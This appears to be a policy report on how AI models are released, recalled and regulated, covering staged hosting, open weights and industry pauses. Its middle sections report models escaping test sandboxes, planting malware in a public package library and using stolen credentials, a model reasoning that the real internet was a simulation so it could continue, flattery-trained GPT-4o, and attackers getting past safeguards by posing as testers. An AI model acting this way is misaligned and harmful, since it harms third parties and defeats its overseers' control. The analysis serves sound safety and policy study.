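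Waiting is also pointless if nobody can learn anything without a release. Fisher and Hanemann accept that this reverses the usual conclusion, as when an oil company has to drill an exploratory well to find out whether there is any oil. But they add that it matters a great deal how much development is needed to learn. Suppose that use by a tenth of the eventual users would reveal whether a model is harmful, and that the harm and benefit are proportional to the number of users. Even if nobody can withdraw the model from this first group, starting with them is worth 8.7, compared with 6 for a full release and 3 for waiting without learning anything. A developer can limit the first release in this way by hosting the model, but not by publishing its weights.

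How much developers can learn before release depends on the harm. They can test in private whether a model gives dangerous instructions, but not how millions of people will come to depend on it. Some mistakes become evident only after release, so correcting them afterwards matters more. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) shows that this does not always justify a second review. If an activity is costly to undo, a regulator may sometimes do better to promise not to reopen its decision.

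The option argument also applies to regulation. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* notes that governments rarely remove rules, so a regulator can gain by waiting for better information. Winter and Bullock therefore want governments to avoid heavy rules for now and to spend almost without limit on the expertise, information and legal powers they may need later. This keeps the government's choices open, but if a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights in the meantime, no one can keep that model private.

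Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that AI rules may be easier to reverse than most, and that trying out parts of an approval system would teach regulators things they could not learn otherwise. The history of recombinant DNA suggests that how easily rules can be changed depends partly on procedure, since the NIH revised its guidelines regularly only once it had an established process for doing so.

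## How companies release models they host themselves

A company that hosts its model can start with a small share of its users, as in the two-period example, see what goes wrong, and then decide whether to let in more. AI companies call this staged release. OpenAI made it well known in 2019 with GPT-2, although it published that model's weights instead of hosting it.

GPT-2 could continue a sentence into several paragraphs of plausible prose. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so in February 2019 it published only a version about a twelfth of the full size. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In the meantime, researchers measured how credible readers found the model's articles and built software to recognise them. Two computer science graduates made their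 own copy of the full model with about $50,000 of computing and published it in August, so OpenAI's decision to withhold the original until November probably did little to limit access to a model of that kind.

Some critics called the caution a publicity stunt, and GPT-2 looks harmless today. Staged release also suited GPT-2 poorly, because OpenAI could not recall any version it had released. For GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI kept the weights and let customers send requests to its servers, partly so that it could cut off harmful uses. It has since argued that it learns things from gradual release that it cannot learn from tests, because no tester can imagine everything that millions of people will try. This is close to Thierer's argument for learning by use, except that the developer can cut off access to the model.

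### One model's way to the public

Claude Mythos Preview, a model developed by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, went through most of the steps of a modern hosted release in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test report it published with the model, describes how the process began.

A company's own staff are the first to use a new model, and they may let it work on internal code and servers. Mythos Preview looked so capable during training that Anthropic spent 24 hours checking its behaviour before staff could use it widely, which it had not done with any earlier model. Staff began using it widely on 24 February. Anthropic called it the best-behaved model it had trained, but warned that its rare misbehaviour was more worrying because the model was so skilled. Anthropic later said that in one case the model had searched running programs for users' credentials.

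Staff also tested what the model could do. They ran some tests on a version without safeguards, because refusals would hide its abilities. In an uplift trial, for example, some volunteers plan laboratory work on a virus with the model's help and others plan it without, to measure how much the model adds. Outside testers, including government bodies, examined hacking, manipulation, loss of control and help with weapons. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports a significant improvement in simulated multi-step cyberattacks.

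A safety framework should turn such results into a decision. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish one, and these frameworks typically require particular safeguards before the company releases a model with a particular dangerous capability. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, so it launched the model with stricter filters and security. Anthropic judged the catastrophic risks from Mythos Preview to be low, but it was less confident than with any earlier model that the model could not speed up AI research enough to make two years of progress in one.

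Anthropic nevertheless kept the model from the public, largely because it was so good at breaking into software. According to a footnote in the system card, the framework did not require this. The decision is reassuring about the people who made it, but different managers, or the same ones if the company were in a worse financial position, could have released the model without violating the framework.

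### A head start for defenders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a group of organisations that maintain important software, for security work only. This programme, Project Glasswing, let them fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

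Sceptics suspected that claims about Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities were exaggerated, so the research group Epoch AI compiled the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026). An attacker needs to find a weakness in a program and build an exploit, a working method of using the weakness to break in, and Epoch treated these as separate skills. It combined about fifteen tests, most of them on exploits, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was generally available, was two or three months ahead of the trend.

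The evidence on finding software flaws was less clear. In May, 21 large organisations recorded about 3.6 times as many serious flaws as in a typical month of 2025. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, so people were searching much harder, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that the model did better than older tools.

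Epoch's review supports the decision to withhold the model, because exploits turn known flaws into attacks. It gives weaker support to the idea that defenders needed this particular model, since a large budget for searching with older models might have given them much of the same benefit.

Restricted access also has a drawback. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* points out that a barely regulated private company now held powerful attacks on almost every well-known program, and that thieves had much more reason to steal the model's weights. If the weights were stolen, the hosted model would be as hard to recall as an open-weight one.

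Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. The US government forced it off the market from 12 June to 1 July. Filters check users' requests and the model's answers, and block prohibited hacking help. Selected partners could use Mythos 5, which runs without those filters.

### Watching users and taking a model back

Hosting also lets a company see misuse. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group it linked to the Chinese state was using Claude to attack about thirty organisations. The attackers had posed as security testers and broken the work into innocent-looking pieces. Anthropic described the campaign as the first documented large cyberattack carried out mostly by AI (Smith, 2025). The company closed the accounts and warned the victims, but a few of the break-ins had already succeeded. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering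 misuse of AI* (2026) describes other operations it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. These reports cover only the misuse a company detects, so they can't show how much it misses.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, feed their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

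OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the likely cause. In one stage of training, an automatic system scores the model's answers, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like to hear that they are right, so these ratings can favor flattery. OpenAI thinks the new score and other changes weakened the influence of the score that had kept flattery in check.

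Before launch, the update did well on automated tests, but none of them measured flattery. A small group of ordinary users who tried it also liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favourable results and launched it. The update reached everyone by Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

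The recall worked about as well as anyone could hope, but the staged release failed because users in the small trial liked the model's flattery. A developer learns from a limited release only what it thinks to measure, and people are poor judges of flattery aimed at themselves. OpenAI already had a written standard that might have helped. Former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025) that the company's published rules for model behaviour have a section against sycophancy. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good.

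The longer people have used a model, the harder it is to withdraw. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users who had grown attached to the old model protested, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. This was a small case of the Collingridge dilemma, even though OpenAI had kept full technical control of the model.

### Harm before release

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, while trying to cheat on a hacking test. The models had escaped a sealed computer system through a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). It later found a fourth case.

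Other developers had similar incidents. Meta said in August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, in tests run by the security firm Irregular. Irregular was also involved in the incidents at the other three developers (Willison, 2026), and a mistake by a shared supplier can affect several developers.

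In Anthropic's tests, the model had to steal a secret from an invented company. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Mythos 5 wrote a malicious program and uploaded it to the public library from which most Python programmers install their software. The program stayed there for about an hour, and 15 computers ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model then used stolen credentials to enter that company's systems.

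The model wrote early in its reasoning that uploading the program to the real internet would be wrong. It then concluded that the internet was a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. An unreleased research model did stop once it recognised that its target was real. But when Anthropic reran that model from earlier points in the same test, it usually continued the attack.

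These break-ins happened during the kind of test that a safety framework or a regulator would ask for, and Anthropic had removed its usual filters to measure the models' full ability. A check at release would have come too late to prevent them, and requiring more testing could have led to more of them. Drug law requires a company to notify the FDA and wait before its first human trial as well as before sale, and the biologists at Asilomar set rules for the experiments themselves. In a letter, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) asked for something similar for AI, with federal standards on testing and containment.

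In the meantime, the companies write their own rules. Anthropic paused its external hacking tests and restarted them with new conditions, which it sets out in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026). Testers should first have the model try to escape the sealed environment, under close supervision and without an internet connection. They should check that each puzzle has a solution, because a model that can't solve a task tends to look for ways around it. They should also tell the model not to use the internet, rather than tell it that there is no internet connection.

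These steps address containment, but Anthropic admits that its checks before release also gave no warning that the models would misbehave this seriously. In a simulated replay, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models still did so about 30 percent of the time.

### The pressure to hurry

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices but that their incentives do not match the public interest. Testing time is one example. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days with its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous abilities were found only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster. This may be true of standard tests, but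 it's hard to see how automation would replace the two months it took to find those abilities.

The same month, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. The reasoning is defensible, because a safeguard achieves less if criminals can use another company's model. But if several companies adopt such a clause, the least careful of them can lower the standard for the others.

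Anthropic's 2023 framework committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, whatever its rivals did. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally, and it now publishes regular reports on its models' risks. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that a promise to stop alone made little sense while competitors pressed ahead. If a careful company stops, careless ones that continue will end up in the lead. But a pause nearly always sets a company back, so a promise that lapses when rivals continue will rarely have any effect.

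Economists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios applied the term to AI companies in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but each does better by continuing, whatever the others do. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies described this pressure in a signed statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

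### What a voluntary pause achieves

Companies sometimes pause parts of model development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause model training, Axios reported. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to the tasks it trains its models on for about a month and found faults in more than a tenth of them, many of which rewarded cheating. It also moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy.

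The largest step came on 30 November, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Anthropic wanted time to protect its weights better and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

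Anthropic has paused some model launches, and as an experiment it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer slowdown, used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect of the six-week training delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic applied it to every new model, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock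 (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model and explain that even waiting periods have modest effects because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

These estimates have wide ranges and rest on a forecast of how AI will improve itself, which nobody has yet been able to check. The two to three days also leave out the delay's main purpose, which was to secure Anthropic's weights before it had a more dangerous model to steal. The six weeks will have been worth far more than three days if they prevent a theft, but they will have achieved almost nothing if the security work turns out badly or would have been finished in time anyway.

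Critics who fear losing control of AI altogether think these steps are far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows down slightly when he should stop. Lifland thinks that safe superintelligence needs many years of extra work, which would require a deal with China because the American lead is much shorter than that. Amodei rejects a full stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He and these critics disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to build such systems safely, and existing forecasts and tests can't settle that.

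### Assessors inside the company

A rival has little reason to slow down just because Anthropic says it has. Adler, who now works on AI standards, had made this point in September about Anthropic's earlier pauses, telling Fortune (2026) that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than ad hoc decisions. For a pause to be verifiable, someone outside the company has to be able to check it.

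In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, roughly the same access as its own staff. Its post *An update on independent evaluators* compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic may remove narrow confidential passages from the evaluators' reports but can't veto the reports. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, including METR. These agreements also let OpenAI ask the assessors to delay publication.

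Anthropic's account of the break-ins shows why an outside view is useful. In July, the company described them as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models, relying largely on the models' written statements that they believed they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew that judgment and said the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, but outsiders could not have made it themselves because the company had not published most of the transcripts.

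Embedded assessors can see more than the independent assessor whom the FTC placed over Facebook's privacy programme, but they have less backing. If METR concludes that a model is unsafe, it can publish that conclusion, but Anthropic can still release the model. The assessors' access also depends on the company's consent. METR's separate investigation of the four break-ins runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree.

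## Open-weight release, which cannot be recalled

OpenAI could undo its flattering update to GPT-4o in about a day because every copy of the model was on its own servers. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot do this.

### What the developer gives up

The filters, monitoring and account bans that protect a hosted model depend on the developer's servers, so none of them apply to a copy someone has downloaded. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests recent models for hacking ability, describes the loss of these controls as permanent in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

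Developers also train their models to refuse harmful requests, and this training does stay in the weights. But anyone with the weights can often remove the refusals easily by training the model further. AISI found that recent open-weight models seldom refused its hacking tasks in the first place.

The developer also stops learning about misuse. If the Chinese state-linked group that Anthropic caught in 2025 had run an open-weight model on its own machines, the model's developer would probably have heard about the attacks from the victims, if at all.

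Many users want this independence. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone. A business can adapt the model to its work. The users who protested when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o could have kept it if OpenAI had published the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, from a model that runs on the phone. By August 2025 developers had shared about 160,000 modified versions of Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's family of open-weight models, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). Many of these versions are probably useless, but no single company would have tried so many things.

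### From a leak to a strategy

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests and some sites complied, but the files stayed easy to find. In June two American senators wrote to Meta to ask how it had weighed the risks. A month later Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download and use.

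Open-weight models were far behind hosted ones at that point. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, averaged four tests and set the best result of each period at 100. Llama 2 scored 39.9, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI hosted, scored 75.7. By December 2024, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had nearly caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4o, scoring 94.1 against 95.5.

American companies then grew more cautious. In 2025 Meta suggested that it might not publish the weights of its most capable future models. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, but two days later it released the stronger GPT-5, whose weights it kept private. Chinese companies went on publishing models close to their best. The strongest in 2026 came from Moonshot AI (the Kimi models) and Z.ai (GLM). The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) attributes their popularity mainly to price. Any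 company with servers can host a model whose weights are public, so competition among hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing.

### How much risk a release adds

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools and models allow. Suppose an open-weight model writes convincing scam emails. If scammers already write such emails with free hosted chatbots, and the same spam filters catch both, the release adds very little risk.

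*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) turned this idea into a procedure. An analyst first specifies who might do what with the model, then estimates how large that danger is without open models and how well existing defences cope. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make things worse, asks how easily defenders could adapt, and states what remains uncertain. Most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps. Some work on biological weapons, for instance, had shown that a model would give out dangerous information without checking how much of it a search engine would have supplied. The paper concluded that the research was too thin to show how much risk open models added, not that the risk was small.

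The procedure becomes more lenient over time because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. If ten releases in a row each raise the risk by 10 percent, each increase looks modest, but the risk ends up about 2.6 times its starting level.

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tested how dangerous other people could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how they trained versions of it to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and at hacking. These versions still did worse than o3, a model that OpenAI already hosted and that fell below the danger threshold in its safety framework. On biology, they did slightly better than other companies' open-weight models. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

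This is the right kind of test for open weights because it assumes the safeguards are already gone. But it measures only what OpenAI's own researchers achieved with a limited budget, and people will keep finding better ways to use the same weights for years.

In July 2026, the UK government's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran similar comparisons on Moonshot's Kimi K3 a few days before its weights were due to be released. One test was a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model for hacking, and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, with nobody defending the network. When the testers gave the models known flaws in a browser component,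 K3 never built the most serious kind of exploit, while the strongest models did so on about 20 of 41 tasks (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

K3 therefore seems to have added little to what the best hosted models could already do with their safeguards off, which is how the testers ran them to measure their full ability. The public versions have safeguards on, and an attacker who can't get past them has to choose between K3 and older open-weight models. For that attacker, K3 was a clear improvement. The marginal risk of an open-weight release depends on how well the hosted models' safeguards work, as well as on how capable the models are.

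### Abuse imagery

The clearest harm so far has come from open image models. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery online, found more than 20,000 AI-made images that users of a single dark-web forum had posted in one month. Its analysts examined about 11,000 of them and judged nearly 3,000 to be criminal. The IWF's *How AI is being used to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023) explains that offenders could legally download everything they needed and then make as many images as they liked offline, where nobody could detect them. The IWF recorded 13 AI-made abuse videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. Those figures count only what its analysts found and don't show which tool made each video.

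The marginal risk is unusually easy to see here. Before these models existed, making a new realistic image of child sexual abuse required either abusing a child or some skill at editing photographs. Hosted image generators can also be abused. In January 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people on request, but the company restricted the feature after several governments put pressure on it.

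Nobody could recall Stable Diffusion, an image model whose weights Stability AI and its partners published in 2022. Within months Stability AI released a second version, trained on data filtered to remove sexual images. Many users disliked it and stayed with the old one. In 2024 the company Runway took down its copy of version 1.5, one of the most popular versions, and other people put copies back online. A company can move every user of a hosted model to a safer successor, but users of an open-weight model switch only if they prefer the new one.

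### How long the head start lasts

Hosted models are usually better than the best open-weight ones, so new abilities tend to appear first where a company can still control them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the number of days between the first time a publicly available hosted model reached a given score on an index of many tests and the release of an open-weight model with that score. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score.

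The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, so by 3 December it was 93 days. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind when Amazon published its weights on 1 December. The lag at release has followed no steady trend. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026.

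Other estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch AI estimates that it has averaged four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Developers can train towards public questions, so the longer figure may be more accurate.

For hacking, AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched the hacking ability of a hosted model released four months earlier. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a somewhat longer lag for its successor, GLM-5.3. These estimates exclude companies' unreleased models, which may have reached the same level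 earlier.

AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 less than five months later. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that this model can also build complete exploits by itself, although Barry's estimate suggests that it was still weaker than Mythos Preview. Fasano and his colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai.

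Defenders also have to repair the flaws they find and get the repairs to users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) studied the delay between these two steps in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. Mozilla publishes the code of its Firefox fixes before it ships them to users, so an attacker can read a fix and work out the flaw it repairs. The researchers asked GLM-5.3 to do this for the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. It succeeded every time, for about $1,000 of computing per version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. The resulting exploits would have let an attacker read files on the computer of anyone who opened the attacker's web page.

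The experiment had cost more than $100,000 by the time the method worked, and spending a similar sum on Google's Chrome browser produced nothing. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also relied on an unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. Still, the $1,000 matters more than the $100,000 because only the first attacker has to work out the method. Ament and his colleagues advise browser makers to keep fixes private until release and to release them faster. They make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

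Defenders without early access also get a shorter head start. A volunteer who maintains a small open-source program may have had no access to Mythos Preview, and may first get a comparable tool when a company publishes one. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai made this argument for GLM-5.3, saying that advanced defensive tools should reach small security teams as well as a few chosen companies.

### Safeguards that stay in the weights

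Z.ai relied mainly on delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights. On 14 August it warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards, giving selected security partners access first (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). It then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. When Fasano and his colleagues simulated attackers, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

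Hosting a model before publishing it can be very valuable. In the two-period example, which uses invented numbers, publishing at once with no recall was worth 6. If the developer instead hosts the model for the first period and publishes it only if it proves sound, the total is 12 (3 in the first period and 9 in the second), the same as for a hosted release that can be withdrawn. This assumes that hosting reveals every harmful model, which is too optimistic. A hosted model still has its safeguards, so the company learns little about what people will do once they remove them. Moonshot also hosted K3.1 Pro for only about eleven days before publishing the weights. That is long enough to notice something like GPT-4o's flattery, which OpenAI saw within a weekend, but many harms take longer to appear.

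Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a more durable safeguard, because anyone who wants the model to have that knowledge must then supply it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by removing text related to biological weapons before training models from scratch. The filtering did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities. When the researchers tried to restore the knowledge with up to 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) of relevant material, the filtered models resisted far better than models with conventional safeguards. The models were small by current standards, and they could still use dangerous information supplied while they were running, for example through a search tool.

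Moonshot tried a version of this on a much larger model, leaving cyberattack material out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maier (2026) calls Moonshot's account of how it measured and reduced the model's ability to write exploits unusually frank for a launch post. According to The Next Web, the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 percent to 81 percent, while the earlier K3 had scored 33 percent. The filtering therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. The same result sounds better when described as a doubling of the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent.

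There are two likely reasons why so much of the hacking skill survived. K3.1 Pro builds on the same base model as K3, so Moonshot probably filtered only the later stages of training and left in whatever the base had already learned. Hacking also overlaps heavily with ordinary programming, and a model that can find and repair a subtle bug has most of the knowledge needed to exploit one. Knowledge about a particular dangerous virus is narrower and easier to remove, so filtering looks more promising against biological weapons than against hacking.

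AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) confirms that the filtered model is still highly capable. AISI tested both models on three new simulated networks with stronger security measures than its earlier ones. K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released to selected partners in June. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

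### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and within days the press reported that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. On 24 July, companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, asking Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on downloadable AI models" (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*). The letter grew from 25 signatories to 235, according to Willison (2026), *Open letters about AI development*. The signatories argued that relying only on closed models is also unsafe, because such models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect".

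The security incidents of that summer support this argument, since the models that broke into other companies' systems during tests all came from developers of closed models. The signatories also had commercial reasons. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and Microsoft rents out servers. Michele Catasta, president of the software company Replit, told Fortune (2026) that Chinese models put pressure on prices, which his company would welcome, and that a ban would set an awful precedent.

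Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell access to closed models, signed over the following weekend. This is somewhat surprising because both would gain if Washington shut out their Chinese rivals. OpenAI's support had limits, and in August its president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with hacking skills close to the best available (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*).

Anthropic was the only frontier company that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Amodei responded to the criticism in a blog post on 27 July. He had told an interviewer in 2025 that whether a model was open or closed was a "red herring" and that he cared about how good it was. Anthropic's later analysis of GLM-5.3 raises a more specific concern. Fasano and his colleagues accept that the model helps defenders too, but they think its weak safeguards significantly increase what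 malicious attackers can do. Anthropic would gain from restrictions on open-weight rivals, which does not make its measurements wrong but is a reason to prefer AISI's where the two overlap.

According to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban and declined it by September. The underlying argument is about who should control the technology. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski objects that a few private companies are coming to decide who may work at the frontier and on what. His example is an Anthropic policy under which a product could quietly give worse answers when users seemed to be training a competing model. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski complains that the company assumed the decision was its to make. Cerf had the same worry about network owners, and Konwinski cites him and Berners-Lee as people who kept the internet permissionless.

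The comparison leaves out how much the open internet owed to regulators. It also offers little guidance on safety, because the early internet's owners were not withholding anything as dangerous as a tool for breaking into most software. Konwinski himself rejects "openness at all costs". He wants a publicly supported research commons with enough computing power for scientists to work near the frontier without joining a company. Such a commons would give more people access to strong models, but the people running it would still have to decide which weights to publish.

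AI Frontiers makes the strongest general case for publishing by default. It concedes that a developer may be unable to withdraw an open-weight model, but argues that others can reduce the harm. For example, banks can block suspicious payments and laboratories can check orders for dangerous materials. It concludes that governments should restrict open models only when they have good evidence of an unacceptable risk that nobody can reduce more cheaply by other means. Its claim that even the best models gave bad actors only "negligible advantages" was reasonable in August 2025, but the Firefox experiment shows that this is no longer true for hacking. The article's fallback proposal, independent evaluation before release, has held up better.

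The Manhattan Institute's proposal also depends on evaluation. American AI companies have asked Congress for a safe harbour, meaning protection from antitrust suits, so that they can cooperate against security threats and against rivals who copy their models. Under the proposal, companies that claim this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation. This would require a check before the one step that nobody can undo, and give users an American alternative to Chinese models. The schedule is the risky part, because review deadlines seem to have made mistakes more likely at the FDA, which can at least withdraw a drug afterwards. The arrangement also would not bind Moonshot or Z.ai, and as the unilateralist's curse implies, a single willing publisher could release a model that every other company would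 withhold.

### Preparing for models that nobody can withdraw

If the weights of strong models will become public whatever any one company or country does, it makes sense to prepare for that. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience means making the rest of society harder to damage, so that safety does not depend on keeping every dangerous model away from people who would misuse it. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will take much longer to change how they work, and that this will largely determine AI's effects.

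In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that trying to stop powerful AI from spreading makes society more fragile. Restriction works only if everyone complies, and it leaves a few companies where a single failure, such as a theft of weights, can defeat the whole policy. The point about compliance fits the events of 2026 well. The point about theft is less convincing, because a theft would do less additional damage if the weights were already public only because their release would already have done that damage.

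Resilience works better against some harms than others. It works best for software, where a repaired flaw stays repaired and the owner can use the same model as an attacker to find the flaw first. But some machines get repairs very late, and a hospital scanner that runs old software may never get them. Against an epidemic, governments can screen orders for dangerous DNA, improve ventilation and prepare to make vaccines faster, but Covid-19 spread around the world long before the first vaccine was ready. Charities and websites can find and remove abuse imagery, but they can't stop someone from making it at home.

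Faster updates also cost money, and the companies that publish weights do not pay for them. Browser makers, hospitals and volunteers do.

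## Government gates for frontier AI

In most countries no official decides in advance which AI models a company may release, so everyone else has to prepare for whatever appears. In July 2023 Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors proposed requiring official approval before release for the most capable models. Several of them worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which would have needed licences under the proposal.

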